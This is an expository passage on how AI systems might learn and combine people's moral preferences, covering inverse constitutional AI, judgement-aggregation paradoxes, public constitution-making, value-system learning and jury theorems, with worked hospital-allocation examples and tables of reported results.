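Hooker and Kim also object that violating a person's autonomy would have to count for more when more people stand to gain from it, and they see no reason why it should. Suppose a company could benefit 10,000 shareholders by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. If each shareholder's benefit counts as 1, the violation of the manager's autonomy would have to count as −10,001 to prevent this, but with one shareholder, −2 would be enough.

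This is a good objection to adding up duties, but a logical rule can avoid it. Hooker and Kim quote a rule that the Andersons' method learned for healthcare workers whose patients refuse treatment. The worker should challenge the refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would cause harm or forgo a large benefit. Under this rule, the worker accepts a fully autonomous refusal however large the benefit of treatment. A weighted sum can't guarantee that, because a large enough benefit will outweigh any fixed penalty.

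### Extracting a constitution from people's choices

GenEth requires experts to put a number on every feature. A language model can instead read two options and suggest in words why somebody preferred one of them. Constitutional AI, a training method that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, judges a model's answers using a list of principles in ordinary language, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses the process. It starts with people's choices between pairs of answers and looks for a short constitution that would lead a language model to make the same choices.

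Their method has five steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model sees one pair of answers and the person's choice, and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". Two differently worded prompts encourage it to suggest both good and bad reasons.
2. **Cluster.** A second model converts each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm groups similar principles together.
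3. **Remove duplicates.** The program keeps one randomly chosen principle from each group.
4. **Test.** A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and reports which answer it favours, or that it isn't relevant.
5. **Filter.** The program discards principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs or that are wrong more often than right. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

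A language model checks the constitution by reading the whole list and choosing between the answers in each pair. Testing and filtering were the most important steps. In one experiment, the researchers made up 30 choices based on three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs. The constitution reproduced 87% of these choices, but only 52% when the program picked principles without testing them. Leaving duplicates in had mixed effects across four experiments and never changed the result by more than 7 percentage points.

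The first step can produce principles that are useless for other cases. Henneking and Beger (2025) ran the method in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, and one principle it produced was "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. Because the third step picks at random, it can keep such a principle instead of a more general one from the same group. Henneking and Beger asked for more general principles and kept the one closest to the centre of each group. This barely changed accuracy on choices between real chatbot answers, which went from 60.7% to 60.6%. A constitution about cats, dogs and other irrelevant matters scored 56.6% on the same choices, so the principles extracted from the data added only about four points.

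### How well constitutions reproduce people's choices

Findeis and colleagues extracted constitutions for two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and for two groups of people born in different regions. They picked the users because their preferences differed. For each group, they used only choices that involved one particular chatbot, which earlier research had found the group to like or dislike more than other people did. The table shows how often the language model GPT-4o made the same choices as the people:

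| Whose choices | Number of choices | With their own constitution | With no constitution | With the other user's or group's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 12 | 93% | 83% | 83% |
| User B | 9 | 94% | 89% | 80% |
| Group A | 30 | 77% | 58% | 50% |
| Group B | 80 | 61% | 57% | 38% |

Each constitution worked best for the people it came from. Group A's principles favoured concise answers, while Group B's often favoured more detail. But the improvement for each user was about one choice or less. The researchers also tested all four constitutions on the same choices they had used to write them, because they had too few choices to set some aside for testing. A constitution could therefore score well just by describing those particular answers.

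In another experiment, the researchers used 65 choices to write the constitution and a separate 65 to test it. On ordinary preferences, GPT-4o matched people's choices 73% of the time without a constitution and 68% with one. When the researchers reversed all the choices, it matched the reversed choices 27% of the time without a constitution and 66% with one. A constitution therefore helps mainly when people want something different from what the model would choose without one.

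Even an accurate constitution may not contain the principles people used. Findeis and colleagues point out that very different lists can fit the same choices equally well. In data from two large sets of comparisons, a principle of choosing the "overly lengthy" answer matched about 57% of people's choices where it applied, but few people would endorse it. It might describe a bias, or long answers might tend to have some other quality that people like. A designer can at least show people the written principle and ask whether they accept it.

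### Different decisions from the same list

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, argue that a list of principles isn't yet a decision rule. Their team includes Findeis. Suppose a hospital's constitution has three principles and patient B, from the earlier example, has a young child:

| Principle | Patient it favours |
|---|---|
| Prefer the patient who would gain more life | A |
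| Prefer the patient who has waited longer | B |
| Prefer the patient with young children | B |

The list is compatible with both decisions, since B wins by two to one if every principle gets one vote, but A wins if the first principle takes priority. Counting votes also makes the result depend on how the author divides up the principles. If somebody adds "prefer the patient who has spent more years on dialysis", B will usually gain another vote for nearly the same reason as one it already has. If a language model is given the whole list, its own preferences may determine the decision, and nobody can tell from the constitution what those preferences are.

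To measure how much this matters, Clifford and colleagues kept the principles fixed and changed only how they were applied. They used six language models and three sets of preferences between chatbot answers, with up to 30 principles in each constitution. In one method, a language model read the whole constitution and chose an answer. In another, the model applied each principle separately and the program took a majority vote. Some reward training also treats principles as voters in this way. A third method followed the applicable principle that had been most accurate on the training data.

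On average, the language model's choices and the majority vote agreed on only 73.4% of new comparisons. The researchers then dropped principles that rarely applied or were often wrong on a small sample, and had the model rewrite the mediocre ones after showing it where they succeeded and failed. Agreement rose to 78.4%.

| Way of applying the principles | Matches people's choices, original principles | Matches people's choices, refined principles |
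|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote among the principles | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Most accurate applicable principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |

If the first two methods made their mistakes independently, they would agree on about 53% of comparisons with the original principles, so the constitution has some influence. But after refinement, the two methods were almost equally accurate and still disagreed on more than a fifth of comparisons. A designer can't use accuracy to decide which method represents people better, and the choice would change many decisions.

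The meaning of a single principle can also depend on who applies it. When two different language models both rated a principle as relevant, they favoured the same answer only 72% to 73% of the time. A single model repeating the task favoured the same answer about 80% of the time. So some of the disagreement comes from inconsistency within a model, and the rest comes from differences in how the models interpret the same sentence. Refining the principles hardly reduced this disagreement.

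### Three judges and two premises

Even precise principles can produce contradictions when a group votes on them. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal sit on a panel that decides whether a patient should get a treatment. They all accept that the patient should get it if and only if the patient needs it and would benefit from it.

| | Does the patient need it? | Would the patient benefit? | Is treatment due? |
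|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cal | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Three judges might have to decide whether a contract forbade something and whether the defendant did it. Even if each judge is consistent, a majority can accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them, that the defendant broke the contract. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It is also known as the doctrinal paradox because it can arise in courts.

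The gap between support for each condition and support for all of them together can widen as the number of conditions grows. If there are three conditions and a separate 20% of people reject each one, each condition has 80% support but only 40% of people accept all three. If there are ten conditions and a separate 10% reject each one, each condition has 90% support but nobody accepts all ten.

### The List-Pettit theorem

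The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that replacing majority voting with another method doesn't solve the problem. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two independent propositions, such as need and benefit, and the claim that both are true. No method of combining their judgements meets all four of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the method works for every combination of individual judgements, as long as each person is consistent and has a view on every proposition.
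- Anonymity: exchanging two people's judgements makes no difference to the result.
- Systematicity: the group's view of a proposition depends only on people's views of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- Collective rationality: the group has a view on every proposition, its views are consistent, and it accepts whatever follows from them.

The panel shows why. Two judges accept that the patient needs treatment, two accept that the patient would benefit, and two accept that treatment is not due. Each claim has a different pair of supporters, but under anonymity it doesn't matter which judges they are. By systematicity, the method must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the group must believe that the patient doesn't need treatment and wouldn't benefit but that treatment is due, which is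 also a contradiction. Similar arguments work for groups of other sizes.

Systematicity plays much the same role as independence of irrelevant alternatives does in Arrow's theorem, since both limit what information the method can use. In practice, groups give up systematicity more often than the other conditions, by voting on some propositions and deriving the rest.

### Voting on premises or on conclusions

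The patient gets the treatment if the panel votes on need and benefit and derives the conclusion from those votes, but not if it votes only on the conclusion.

Voting on premises gives the group a consistent explanation that it can apply to later cases. But it overrules two of the three judges on the decision itself, which may be the part they care about most. It also gives judges a reason to lie. Ben thinks that treatment is not due, and if he falsely denies that the patient needs it, most judges no longer vote that the patient does, and the panel refuses treatment. When the judges vote on the conclusion, Ben has no reason to lie, but the panel can't give the patient a reason for refusing that most judges accept, because most think the patient needs the treatment and most think it would help.

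The two methods also make different mistakes. Suppose there is a correct answer about need and benefit, and each judge gets each answer right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The chances of a correct decision are:

| Patient | Voting on premises | Voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Needs the treatment and would benefit | 61% | 49% |
| Meets one condition | 83% | 89% |
| Meets neither condition | 95% | 98% |

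Voting on premises finds more of the patients who should be treated, while voting on conclusions wrongly treats fewer of the others. Which is better depends on how common each kind of patient is and how bad each mistake would be. If the judges disagree about what counts as "need", there may be no correct answer to measure these percentages against.

A designer chooses between voting on premises and voting on conclusions when deciding what to collect. A virtual democracy combines only rankings of patients, which are conclusions, while people who vote on the text of a constitution are voting on premises. The same people could therefore get opposite decisions from the two systems, even if both had learned their views perfectly.

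### Letting the public choose principles

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a language model and vote on one another's proposals using Polis, an online platform for large discussions. They then trained a model on a constitution based on statements with broad support.

Polis sorts participants into clusters according to how they vote and looks for statements with high approval in every cluster. Suppose 80% of participants are in one cluster and 20% in another, and we multiply the two approval rates to measure agreement across the clusters:

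| | Approval in larger cluster | Approval in smaller cluster | Overall approval | Product of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 95% | 20% | 80% | 0.19 |
| Second statement | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

The first statement is more popular overall, but the second ranks higher because both clusters support it. This protects a minority only if the clustering groups its members together. If they are scattered across several clusters, they may all object to a statement without lowering its score much.

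Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, wanted a guarantee that holds for every group, even when a language model can write unlimited statements. They were responding to the Habermas machine, a 2024 system that drafts statements from a group's opinions and selects one with the Schulze rule. The Schulze rule elects any statement that beats every other one head-to-head, so a slim majority can override a minority that strongly objects.

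Their alternative uses the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A group can block a statement if all its members prefer every statement in a large enough set to that one, and larger groups need smaller sets. A group with 30% of the people needs a set of more than 70% of the pool, while a group with 60% needs more than 40%. The core is the set of statements that no group can block.

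Chooi and colleagues give a simple way to find such a statement. A program draws a sample of statements, picks a person at random, and removes that person's least favourite. It repeats this with another random person until one statement is left. The number of statements needed doesn't depend on the size of the population, but it grows quickly with the precision required. With a margin of ten percentage points, a 30% group can block a statement only if it prefers more than 80% of the pool to it. By the paper's formula, a 95% chance of success then takes almost 11,000 statements. No person could pick a least favourite from so many, so a program would have to predict each person's choice.

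Smaller samples worked well in simulations with 100 artificial voters, each imitated by a language model, and 100 statements. The methods saw only 20 voters and 20 statements. The researchers measured the margin at which no group of voters could block the chosen statement, so smaller values are better. These are the averages for statements about abortion:

| Method | Margin needed |
|---|---|
| Voters take turns vetoing | 0.0008 |
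| Borda count | 0.0075 |
| Schulze rule | 0.0108 |
| A statement chosen at random | 0.0609 |
| Most first places | 0.0865 |

On all six topics, choosing the statement with the most first-place rankings did worse than choosing at random. The veto method has an advantage in this comparison because the researchers designed the measure around the same idea of blocking. The Borda count, which lacks that advantage, came second on every topic.

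They also asked a language model to write common-ground statements itself. These did fairly well with a mixed population, but when all the artificial voters were conservative, the statements about abortion needed average margins between 0.11 and 0.28, compared with 0.0013 for the veto method. The model did best when it was given descriptions of the voters, so what it treats as common ground seems to depend partly on the population it assumes.

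How well the veto method protects a minority depends on the pool of statements. Suppose the pool has 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. Even a small minority can block the insult, because its members prefer 99% of the pool to it. If half of the statements are insulting and the same minority finds them equally offensive, it can block none of them, because it prefers only the neutral half to them. Whoever writes the statements, or the prompt for the model that generates them, therefore influences how much protection each group gets. Chooi and colleagues say the voters should find the source of the statements broadly acceptable, and suggest generating each statement from the perspective of a randomly chosen voter.

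### What people can agree on without agreeing

Suppose the hospital asks Ana, Ben and Cal to vote on this principle: "Consider both the years of life a patient would gain and the time they have waited." All three would approve it, since they give both features a positive weight. But they would still disagree about patients A and B, because the principle doesn't include an exchange rate between waiting time and life gained.

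A more specific principle could settle the case. For example, A would get the organ under a rule that a decade of life counts as much as 4 years of waiting. But Ana thinks a decade should count as much as 6 years, and Ben and Cal think 2, so all three might reject the rule if the hospital proposed it. A process that selects statements for broad approval will tend to keep the vague principle and drop the specific one. Whoever applies the constitution, possibly a language model that nobody voted for, then has to decide the case.

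The statements can also conflict with one another. Chooi and colleagues' method finds a single statement, so a designer who wants a whole constitution has to run it repeatedly or use another method. If people approve each statement separately, the result may be a list that hardly anyone accepts in full, as with the ten conditions that each had 90% support. The designer could ask people to vote on the complete list, but they might approve it while disagreeing about which principles should take priority when principles conflict. Asking people to rank or weight the principles would make the conflicts explicit, but the designer would then have to combine those rankings or weights as well.

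Clifford and colleagues suggest a more limited remedy. A designer can apply the constitution in several ways and with several language models, and flag the cases where the decision changes. People can then revise the principles after reviewing those cases. In the hospital example, patients A and B would be one such case. Ana, Ben and Cal would have to discuss the exchange rate, or at least learn that they had approved the same sentence for different reasons.

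## Combining value systems or keeping several of them

People who weight named values can disagree about how important a value is or about what it means. Suppose the hospital asks Ana, Ben and Cal how much fairness and efficiency should count, and all three take efficiency to mean years of life gained. Ana and Cal both think it is fair to serve patients in the order they joined the list, but Cal gives fairness more weight. Ben gives fairness the same weight as Ana, but thinks it is fair to favour younger patients because they have had less life so far.

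Researchers who study value-system learning model two kinds of disagreement separately. People can disagree about the value system, which is a person's ranking or weighting of named values, and about the grounding, which is the account of how far each option promotes each value.

### Learning the groundings first

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the two parts with a driver choosing between two routes. The grounding gives each route a score for efficiency, based on travel time, and a score for sustainability, based on fuel use. The driver counts efficiency twice as much as sustainability:

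| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the motorway, although the city route is better on the value they care about more. As with Ana's weights, the figure of 2 means little unless we know the units of the two scores.

The method learns the groundings first. Experts compare pairs of trajectories (sequences of actions, such as whole trips) and rate how much better one serves a given value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network then learns scores that reproduce these ratings. Rankings alone would not be enough because the program later adds the values together. With only rankings, the scores for one value could be rescaled relative to those for another, which would change the weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, graded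 ratings determine the scores of the compared trajectories up to a constant, which cancels out in comparisons.

The second step is to learn each person's weights from their behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the goals that would make the person's observed actions sensible. The program starts with an estimate of the weights, predicts how a person with those weights would act, and adjusts the estimate until the predicted actions occur about as often as the real ones.

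Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulations. In one, firefighters in a burning building weigh professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives even at great personal risk). In the other, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned groundings ordered more than 98% of random pairs correctly for the firefighters and all of them for the drivers. The program recovered the firefighters' weights to within 0.002.

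It did worse on some of the drivers' weights. One simulated driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The estimated weights still predicted 95% of the driver's preferences, because roads that save time also tend to save fuel. A designer who read the estimate would wrongly conclude that the driver cares about the environment.

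The tests were also easy because the simulated people actually followed weighted sums, the graded answers contained no errors, and the program had each person's complete decision rule instead of a sample of their behaviour.

### When people mean different things by fairness

The method assumes that everybody in a society understands the values in roughly the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail. Fairness, for instance, might mean a balance of give and take or an equal division of work. They argue that values have agreed meanings in some fields, such as autonomy and beneficence in medicine, but that the assumption may not hold in multicultural societies.

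If people mean different things by a value, the program can wrongly infer that they disagree about its importance. Suppose the hospital defines fairness by waiting time. Ben ignores waiting time and chooses younger patients, who usually have more life to gain. The program will infer that he cares only about efficiency, even though he gives fairness as much weight as Ana does but defines it differently.

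The designer could look for such cases by asking people directly which of two patients it would be fairer to choose. But averaging the answers can hide a minority view. If 90% of people share one understanding of fairness and 10% hold the opposite one, a grounding that fits the majority still matches 90% of all answers.

### Finding the nearest consensus

*Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) allows people to ground the same value differently. In its model, each person judges how far performing an action promotes or demotes a value, on a scale from −1 to 1, and gives a separate judgment for not performing it. One of the paper's examples is wearing black to a funeral, which is respectful in some cultures but not in others. Each person also states how strongly they prefer one value to another, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference.

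The method combines the judgements first and the preferences second. In both steps it looks for the consensus with the smallest distance to everyone's answers. For a single number, the distance from the consensus c to people's answers x₁, x₂ and so on is:

(s₁|x₁ − c|^p + s₂|x₂ − c|^p + …)^(1/p)

Here s₁ and s₂ measure each person's influence, and the designer chooses p, which can be any number from 1 upwards. A higher p makes large disagreements count for more.

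Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal have equal influence and give fairness weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, with the rest going to efficiency. The table compares three possible consensus weights, with the lowest figure in each column in bold:

| Consensus weight | Sum of distances (p = 1) | Sum of squared distances (p = 2) | Largest distance (p → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **0.8** | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | **0.38** | 0.5 |
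| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.41 | **0.4** |

The consensus is the median, 0.2, when p = 1 and the average, 0.4, when p = 2. As p grows towards infinity, it approaches 0.5, the midpoint between the lowest and highest individual values. Suppose one patient is ahead on efficiency and another on fairness, and they tie at a fairness weight of 0.3. The first patient then gets the organ under p = 1, and the second gets it under p = 2.

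The choice of p also affects how much people can gain by exaggerating. If Cal claims a weight of 1.0 instead of 0.9, the median stays at 0.2, but the average rises to 0.43 and the midpoint to 0.55.

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian, because it minimises total disagreement, and p = ∞ egalitarian, because it minimises the disagreement of the person furthest from the consensus. The first label is confusing because, when people share a grounding, the usual utilitarian rule of adding up their scores corresponds to the average weights, which come from p = 2. With only two values and an odd number of equally influential people, p = 1 gives the same decisions as a majority vote. The egalitarian label can also mislead because, like maximin applied to judges' scores, p = ∞ protects judges rather than patients.

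### Religiosity and permissiveness in 34 countries

Lera-Leri and colleagues applied their method to the European Values Study, a large survey of beliefs. They treated each of 34 countries as one member of a group and considered two values, religiosity and permissiveness. A country's preference for religiosity was the share of its people who called religion important in their lives. The table shows the consensus preference, and figures above 0.5 favour religiosity. The middle row uses the value of p at which the consensus is equally far from the results at the two ends.

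| p | Countries have equal influence | Influence depends on population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| Transition point | 0.543 | 0.512 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When larger countries have more influence, the preferred value changes from permissiveness to religiosity as p rises. Some judgements also change sign. For example, the consensus on whether adoption by homosexual couples promotes permissiveness falls from 0.19 at p = 1 to −0.08 at p = ∞.

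The bottom row is the same in both columns because influence has no effect at p = ∞. Its value of 0.58 is halfway between the Czech Republic's 0.22 and Georgia's 0.94, and the other 32 countries don't affect it. The top left figure is less informative than it looks, because half of the countries are at 0.48 or below and the other half are at 0.51 or above, so every number in between has the same total distance from the countries' values. The method could equally have returned 0.49, which would have reversed the group's preference.

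Lera-Leri and colleagues present the study as a simplified illustration, not a finding about Europe. The study also leaves out disagreement within countries. Germany's 0.36 means 36% of the Germans surveyed called religion important, but the method treats the whole country as having a moderate preference for permissiveness. A 2024 follow-up from the same group, *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, keeps the method and the range of principles from utilitarian to egalitarian.

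### Combining meanings and weights separately

A consensus about what a value means can be a view that nobody holds. If half of a group scores wearing black at a funeral as 1 for respect and the other half scores it as −1, the average is 0, which means neither respectful nor disrespectful.

Combining the two parts separately can even overrule everyone. Suppose Ana and Ben are judging a new allocation policy, and a program multiplies each person's judgements by their weights and adds the results:

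| | Weight on fairness | Weight on efficiency | Judged fairness | Judged efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −1 | 0.62 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Average of each column | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Both people approve of the policy because it does well on the value each cares about most. But the combined value system rejects it because the average judgement is negative for both values. This conflict resembles the discursive dilemma. The last row's total is calculated from the averaged weights and judgements, whereas averaging the two people's totals would give 0.62.

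### Sorting people into groups

A designer can also keep several value systems, one for each group of people with similar priorities. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds these groups from data. Each person compares options in two ways, saying which they prefer overall and which better promotes each value. The method learns a separate set of weights on the values for each group, but all groups share one grounding, which is the measure of how well an option promotes each value.

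The program starts with provisional groups and alternates between two steps. It moves each person to the group whose value system best predicts their choices, then adjusts the groundings and the groups' weights to fit the members better. Occasional random changes help it escape poor solutions. Unlike a hierarchical model, this method gives all members of a group the same weights.

The researchers judge the result by three measures:

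- Coherence is the average share of people's comparisons about individual values that the shared grounding reproduces.
- Representativeness is the average share of each person's overall choices that their group's value system reproduces.
- Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups would choose differently.

The program looks first for the most coherent groundings and then, among those, for the one with the highest value of conciseness / (1 − representativeness). Having more groups usually represents people better, but it also makes the groups harder to tell apart, which lowers conciseness.

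This version learns the groundings and weights together, because its comparisons show only which option is better on a value, not by how much. Suppose a person ranks option X first, Y second and Z third. X is best on the first value and worst on the second, Y is the reverse, and Z is in between on both. If X scores (1, 0), Y scores (0, 1) and Z scores (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produce the person's ranking. If Z scores (0.3, 0.7) instead, no weights can produce it, even though the options are in the same order on each value. A program that fixed the second grounding before learning the weights could therefore never match this person's ranking.

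### Three kinds of train traveller

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the 2025 method on the choices of 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who had each chosen between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. The researchers assumed that the travellers' values were saving time, saving money and comfort.

With a single group, the value system put 99% of the weight on comfort and reproduced 80.7% of choices. When allowed up to 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 or 12 groups, the program always used the maximum. Two groups had the best ratio of conciseness to error but reproduced only 81.5% of choices, so the researchers chose three instead, which reproduced 84.5%.

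| Group | Average number of travellers | Largest weights | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | Comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | Cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

The groups partly match the purpose of people's trips, even though the program had no information about it. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group but only 9% of the whole sample, and people on shopping trips made up 16% of the cost group but 8% of the sample. However, 16% of the cost group is only about six people. The groups may also describe trips as much as people, since somebody who pays for a fast train to a meeting may choose a cheap one at the weekend.

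The travellers never said what comfort meant to them. The researchers defined it as fewer changes and less time between trains, and used their own definitions to generate the comparisons about each value. The perfect coherence score therefore shows that the program learned those definitions, but not whether the travellers shared them. In 28% of cases, neither route was better on both counts, so the program could give either one the higher comfort score. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect this freedom is why the single group put almost all its weight on comfort. The model's comfort scores may partly reflect other factors that helped to predict people's choices.

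Some of the apparent disagreement between the groups could come from forcing people's choices into a weighted sum of three values. In a further experiment, the researchers trained one model for all the travellers without requiring its scores to correspond to those values. Such a flexible model can fit chance patterns, but it reproduced about 96% of choices, far more than three separate value systems did.

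### Groups in simulated fires and traffic

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to decisions that unfold over many steps. For each group, the program learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. It starts from a fixed set of comparisons, then collects people's preferences about new trajectories that its current policies produce. This helps because a policy may lead to situations that the original comparisons didn't cover.

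The objective is similar to the earlier one. After coherence, the program minimises (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness), which puts more emphasis on representing people well. The designer sets only a maximum number of groups, and the program leaves some empty.

The tests again used simulated people. Fifteen firefighters had five different value systems, and 28 users of a self-driving car had 14 different ways of weighing safety, comfort and reaching the destination. The researchers compared the new method with the 2025 one and with an existing method that learns several objectives but does not look for groups:

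| Method | Firefighters' choices reproduced | Car users' choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 method | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| Existing method | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| New method | 96.8% | 90.8% |

The new method found four groups of firefighters in eight of ten runs and five in the other two. It reduced the car users' 14 value systems to between four and six groups. The method is meant to merge similar people, but anyone whose priorities fall between two groups gets a policy designed for different priorities.

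In the car simulation, the learned grounding for comfort agreed with only 75% of people's comparisons, which makes a group's weight on comfort hard to interpret. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also report that two groups with different value systems sometimes ended up with the same policy. All the simulated people shared one grounding, so neither test shows what happens when people disagree about what a value means.

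### Matching how the population divides

Sorting people into groups requires a record of who gave which answers. Daniel Halpern and colleagues avoid this requirement in a 2025 paper, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. They train a set of reward models instead of one and aim for pairwise calibration, which means that if 70% of people prefer one response to another, reward models with 70% of the total weight should give the preferred response the higher score.

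In the earlier example with two camps, a single reward model could not reproduce all three 55% majorities among patients M, V and N. Two reward models can, if one, weighted 55%, ranks the patients as the larger camp does and the other, weighted 45%, ranks them as the smaller camp does.

A set of reward models may be calibrated and still not match real groups. The two towns discussed earlier each split evenly on both crash dilemmas, but for different reasons. Models based on either town's principles would be perfectly calibrated for both dilemmas in both towns. Calibration on each pair therefore preserves the size of a disagreement but not necessarily the reasons for it.

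Another 2025 paper, *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, aims for a single policy that chooses at random, with probabilities that reflect how many people favour each option. Pooled comparisons don't show how many people rank an option first, but they do set an upper limit. Everyone who ranks an option first also prefers it to each of its rivals, so the share of people who rank it first can't exceed the share who prefer it in its worst head-to-head comparison.

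For M, V and N, these limits are 55%, 45% and 45%. Dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities:

| Patient | People who rank the patient first | Upper limit from comparisons | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 55% | 55% | 38% |
| V | 0% | 45% | 31% |
| N | 45% | 45% | 31% |

Random dictatorship would give each camp its full share, but it requires knowing each person's first choice. The policy based on comparisons guarantees each camp only part of its share, here about 69%. It also gives V almost a one-in-three chance, although nobody ranks V first. That is attractive here because V is a good compromise, but the method would give V the same chance if both camps considered it barely better than their last choice.

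The two approaches suit different uses. A developer with a calibrated set of reward models can train a separate language model on each and let users choose one. The population-proportional policy gives everyone the same system, whose answers vary from one occasion to another.

### One organ and several value systems

Keeping several value systems works best when different people can get different results. A route planner can give one driver the fastest route and another the route that uses the least fuel, and neither has to accept the other's priorities.

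A hospital with one kidney can't divide it between patients A and B in proportion to the support for each. Even if it has kept Ana's, Ben's and Cal's separate fairness weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, it still has to decide how to use them. If the patients tie at a weight of 0.3, the median (0.2) and the average (0.4) favor different patients, so the hospital has to choose between using the median, using the average and drawing lots among the three judges. Matching patients with judges who share their values would not help either, because A and B might belong to different groups and both need the same kidney.

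The same is true of a public rule, such as the score that ranks patients for a lung transplant. Officials could publish a separate ranking for each group's value system, which would show patients how much their place depends on whose values count. But when a lung becomes available, they need one ranking to decide who gets the first offer.

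## Whether the combined rule has moral authority

A patient ranked second may ask why they should accept that ranking. The officials could claim that it predicts what people would choose, is a fair compromise among people who disagree, or is morally right.

The first claim is the easiest to test. Researchers can ask people about new cases and compare their answers with the rule's choices.

Calling the combined rule a fair compromise requires a standard of fairness, which people may dispute, and a record of who wins and loses. Accurate predictions aren't enough, because a rule that always sides with the same 51% predicts the result of every majority vote while the other 49% never get their way. Averaging weights can also give a minority less than its share of disputed cases.

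Anyone who claims that the combined rule is morally right needs reasons that don't depend on how many people agree with it. Suppose nearly everyone in a town would pass over a patient for having been homeless. A rule learned from their choices could predict those choices perfectly and satisfy almost every resident while treating these patients unjustly.

These aims can require a program to behave differently. Conitzer and colleagues note that people's verdicts can change with the wording of a dilemma. A program meant to predict those verdicts should change its answer too, but one meant to judge coherently may need to ignore the wording.

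To justify their system, Noothigattu and colleagues borrow the idea that when the correct ethical principles aren't available, we must use an "approximation as agreed upon by society." But a rule people agree on may be a good compromise without approximating the correct principles.

### Whether individual mistakes cancel out

Some critics worry that a program that learns morality from people can never be better than they are. Conitzer and colleagues reply that combining many people's views may produce a system that is morally better than any individual, because "idiosyncratic moral mistakes made by individual humans are washed out in the aggregate".

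The classic mathematical support for this idea is Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. It applies when a group decides by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each judge must have the same chance of being right, that chance must be above 50%, and the judges must make their mistakes independently. Larger groups are then more likely to be right, and the chance of a correct decision approaches 100% as the group grows.

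Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With 25 judges, the figure is about 98%.

A shared prejudice breaks the condition of independence. Suppose that in 20% of cases, the patient with the weaker claim has a higher social status, and this misleads the judges so much that each is right only 30% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, each judge is right 80% of the time. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority vote now has very different effects on the two kinds of case:

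| Number of judges | Correct when status doesn't mislead | Correct when status misleads | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 76% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | 80% |

Adding judges improves overall accuracy, but it removes the small chance a low-status patient had of a fair decision. A designer who looked only at that figure would think the larger group was better for everyone.

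The example also illustrates what *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) calls a fundamental tension between independence and competence. These judges are competent over all cases, but they tend to make mistakes in the same ones. Their mistakes are independent if we consider only the cases in which status misleads them, but the judges are not competent in those cases.

Judges can also make the same mistake without any prejudice. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List point out that jurors often rely on one shared body of evidence, so their votes aren't independent in the way Condorcet's theorem requires. Similarly, people who answer the same questionnaire all lack whatever information it leaves out.

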